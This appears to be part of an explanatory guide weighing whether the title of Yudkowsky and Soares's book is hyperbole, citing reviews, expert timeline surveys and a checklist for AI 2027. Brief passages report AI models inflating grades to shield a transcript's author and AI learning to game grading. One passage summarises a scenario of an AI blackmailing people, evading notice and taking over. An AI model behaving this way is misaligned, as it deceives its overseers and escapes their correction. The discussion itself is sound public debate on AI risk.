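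### Do Yudkowsky and Soares mean it?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they are "not exaggerating for effect" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a statement quoted in a *Book Review* on the technical-writing site I'd Rather Be Writing. The reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* agreed, calling the title neither hyperbole nor metaphor. Jeremy Williams, who runs the environmental site The Earthbound Report, thought the title so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread until people he respected recommended it. In his *Book Review* of November 2026, he found the book entertaining but its certainty frustrating.

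"Hyperbole" can mean saying more than you believe, or saying more than you have shown. There is good evidence against the first charge. Kraus (2025) opens *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* with a post from 1 April 2022, more than three years before the book. In it, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem. The date made the post look like a joke, but he has held the same view ever since. Raymond Arnold (2025) argues in *The title is reasonable* that nobody who has followed the two authors' writing could think they are pretending.

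Their website qualifies the title. In a passage that Arnold quotes, they say it "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude", and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would mention that while shouting. This is consistent with the statement in the book. They mean "everyone dies" literally, and think it overwhelmingly likely rather than certain. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the probability at 95–99%. Most of the safety advocates he describes would say 5%, 15% or 30%.

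### Have they shown it?

Several reviewers who take the danger seriously make the second charge, which is harder to answer. Piper finds that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". She says Yudkowsky and Soares argue for three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly want something that leads to this, and no existing plan would prevent it. But she finds that they mostly assume two more, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense.

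In the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects mainly to the book's account of how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real test, so it can't learn from its mistakes. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study weaker systems, catch some of them misbehaving, and try again. Collier found only two sentences in the book's introduction about a rapid jump, and nothing that justified it. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the argument doesn't need such a jump, and that the AI in the book's own story doesn't make one. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that the review had used a term that was too extreme, but maintained that the scenario makes no sense without a sharp break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

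Alexander has a similar complaint about that story, in which a company discovers a new way to make its AI much smarter by running it on more chips. He thinks the invention conveniently supplies the sudden change that MIRI expects and most other researchers don't. Arnold answers that companies already increase computing power in large steps, so the story only continues a trend. Even so, the book calls for a worldwide halt on the grounds that there will be no second chance, so it should have explained at length why studying today's systems won't prepare people for later ones.

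Collier also calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and concluded that it would end up with alien values. The book points out that companies now "grow" AI through training they don't fully understand, and treats this as evidence for the same conclusion. An argument can hold for both kinds of machine, but if hand-written AI would have been just as deadly, the fact that companies now grow it adds little support. Training also offers one reason for hope, since modern AI learns from human writing.

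The writer of the newsletter Changing Lanes argued in a hostile review that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, the writer pointed out new evidence against this objection, which few reviewers do. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that bad grades would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that good grades would. The models may have wanted to protect the author, or may have imitated how a kind person would grade.

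Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects that the book's story strings together many unlikely events. By Mowshowitz's account, Marcus lists an AI that builds biological weapons, blackmails everyone in its way and escapes notice throughout. Five steps that each have a 50% chance will all happen about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries many things at once and expects some to fail. If it had five independent ways to win, each with a 20% chance, at least one would work about 67% of the time. Which calculation applies depends on whether people could recover control after a first failed attempt. Marcus thinks they might, while Mowshowitz is confident they could not.

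Adam Becker is more dismissive. His review in The Atlantic, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", has a title hardly milder than the book's. In the passages that Religion News Service quotes, Becker argues that the book shares the technology executives' "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation". This criticises the book's outlook and effects, but its prediction could still be true. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a conversation with Becker, the political scientist Dave Karpf complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. His objection bears more directly on whether the prediction is true, because a machine could be superhuman at mathematics and still unable to run a factory.

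Arnold avoids the problem by taking "it" to mean an AI smart enough to defeat humanity. This makes the title much easier to accept, but less informative about the products that companies will build. Piper, for example, agrees that everybody would die if a company built such a machine, but expects the current projects to produce AI that is superhuman only in some respects.

Favourable reviewers mostly recommend the book despite disagreeing with parts of it. Alexander would give it to ordinary people as an introduction, although he puts his own p(doom) below 25%. According to Mowshowitz, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars but saw significant holes in its central argument, which Mowshowitz himself finds much more convincing. Prosenjit Datta, reviewing it for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, found the style tedious and the hope for international safeguards wishful, but called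 the message extremely important. Some of the harshest critics share part of the book's concern. Marcus thinks governments should worry more about AI, and Collier is seriously worried about superintelligence.

### Can an honest title mislead?

A title can mislead people even if its author believes every word. Someone who sees *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a shop may conclude that scientists agree with it, or that Yudkowsky and Soares have proved it. Neither claim is in the title, but people usually state something this flatly only when it is settled. Shariatmadari notes that the book does not represent the scientific consensus.

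A milder title for the book, such as *Some Risks of Advanced AI*, would have misled readers in another way, by hiding how alarmed Yudkowsky and Soares were. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that campaigners who fear extinction but talk about fake videos or terrorism are the ones being dishonest, and that listeners notice the mismatch. The page also quotes an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, the retired general. Anyone who reads it in full will see that he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, though he says this may be a failure of his imagination.

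Arnold compares the title to that of an imaginary 1950s book, *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*. He thinks that claim would have been wrong, but that its authors would have had good reason to make it. The comparison works if readers can find out why the real book's authors are so sure. Some of MIRI's confidence comes from workshops in which mathematicians tried and failed to find a good way to build an AI that lets people correct its mistakes. The website describes this work, but Arnold admits that the real book doesn't mention it and says it should at least have done so.

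The title therefore honestly states what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but it is a poor guide to other experts' views. A reader can want a halt without being 95% sure of disaster. Piper's article makes the comparison with an aeroplane that has an even chance of crashing, which any sensible person would ground before running tests. But how likely a reader thinks disaster is does affect the choice between policies. The book proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that safety research could halve it, has much less reason to accept that limit.

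### What specialists think now

The most systematic recent check on popular timelines is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May. Its expert panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. To meet the institute's demanding standard for AGI, a system on the market must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed.

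The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition newspapers could easily drop by reporting that "experts predict AGI in 2050". Without that assumption, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the median moves to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. Kokotajlo's median in August 2026 was November 2028, for a definition of AGI that is at least as demanding.

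The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour programming tasks 80% of the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In a later investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz judged this to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

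The published highlights of the panel's forecasts don't include a probability of extinction, so readers can't use them to check the claim that everyone dies. They show that 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on America over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. An expert who expects a positive effect could still see a 10% chance of a terrible one.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, deals with the danger from existing systems. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed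 that the risk is low. METR's conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since if a model is safe only because it is weak, its safety is no evidence that a stronger model will be safe.

Some specialists are more alarmed about timing than Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book did not put a near date on the danger. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for being helpful, and that AI is learning to game the grading. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence.

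In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a roughly 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since built most of the systems people are arguing about today.

Some of these opinions conflict less than they seem to. A person could consistently believe that current models pose little risk, that AGI will probably arrive around mid-century, and that superintelligence would kill everyone if a company built it with current methods. But Christiano and the median panellist can't both be right about how close dangerous AI is.

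### Checks a reader can make

Six questions will catch most of the misunderstandings that popular warnings cause. Here they are with answers for *AI 2027*:

| Question | Answer for *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Does the author claim that catastrophe is possible, likely or near? | Mainly that superintelligence may be near. Catastrophe follows in one of the two endings. |
| Is the date a median or a mode? | A mode. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. |
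| Is it a scenario or a forecast? | A scenario, with separate forecasts published alongside it. |
| Does the headline match the text? | Partly. AI takes over research in 2027, but the mass deaths come in 2030. |
| What would prove the author wrong? | On the date, a 2027 without automated AI research. On the mechanism, automated programming that barely speeds up research. |
| Has the author recorded changes of mind? | Yes, with dates and reasons, and in both directions. |

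People who know only the title of *AI 2027* may think that Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted the end of the world for 2027. Anyone can correct that mistake by reading the story, without knowing anything about AI.

The last two questions are most useful together. An author who names a test in advance but never mentions the result gains credit for openness without risking anything. The AI Futures Project said in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it intends to revise its forecasts regularly, and it had already graded its predictions for 2025. In January 2028 a reader can look up what Kokotajlo expected for 2027, compare it with what happened, and see whether he has published the comparison himself.
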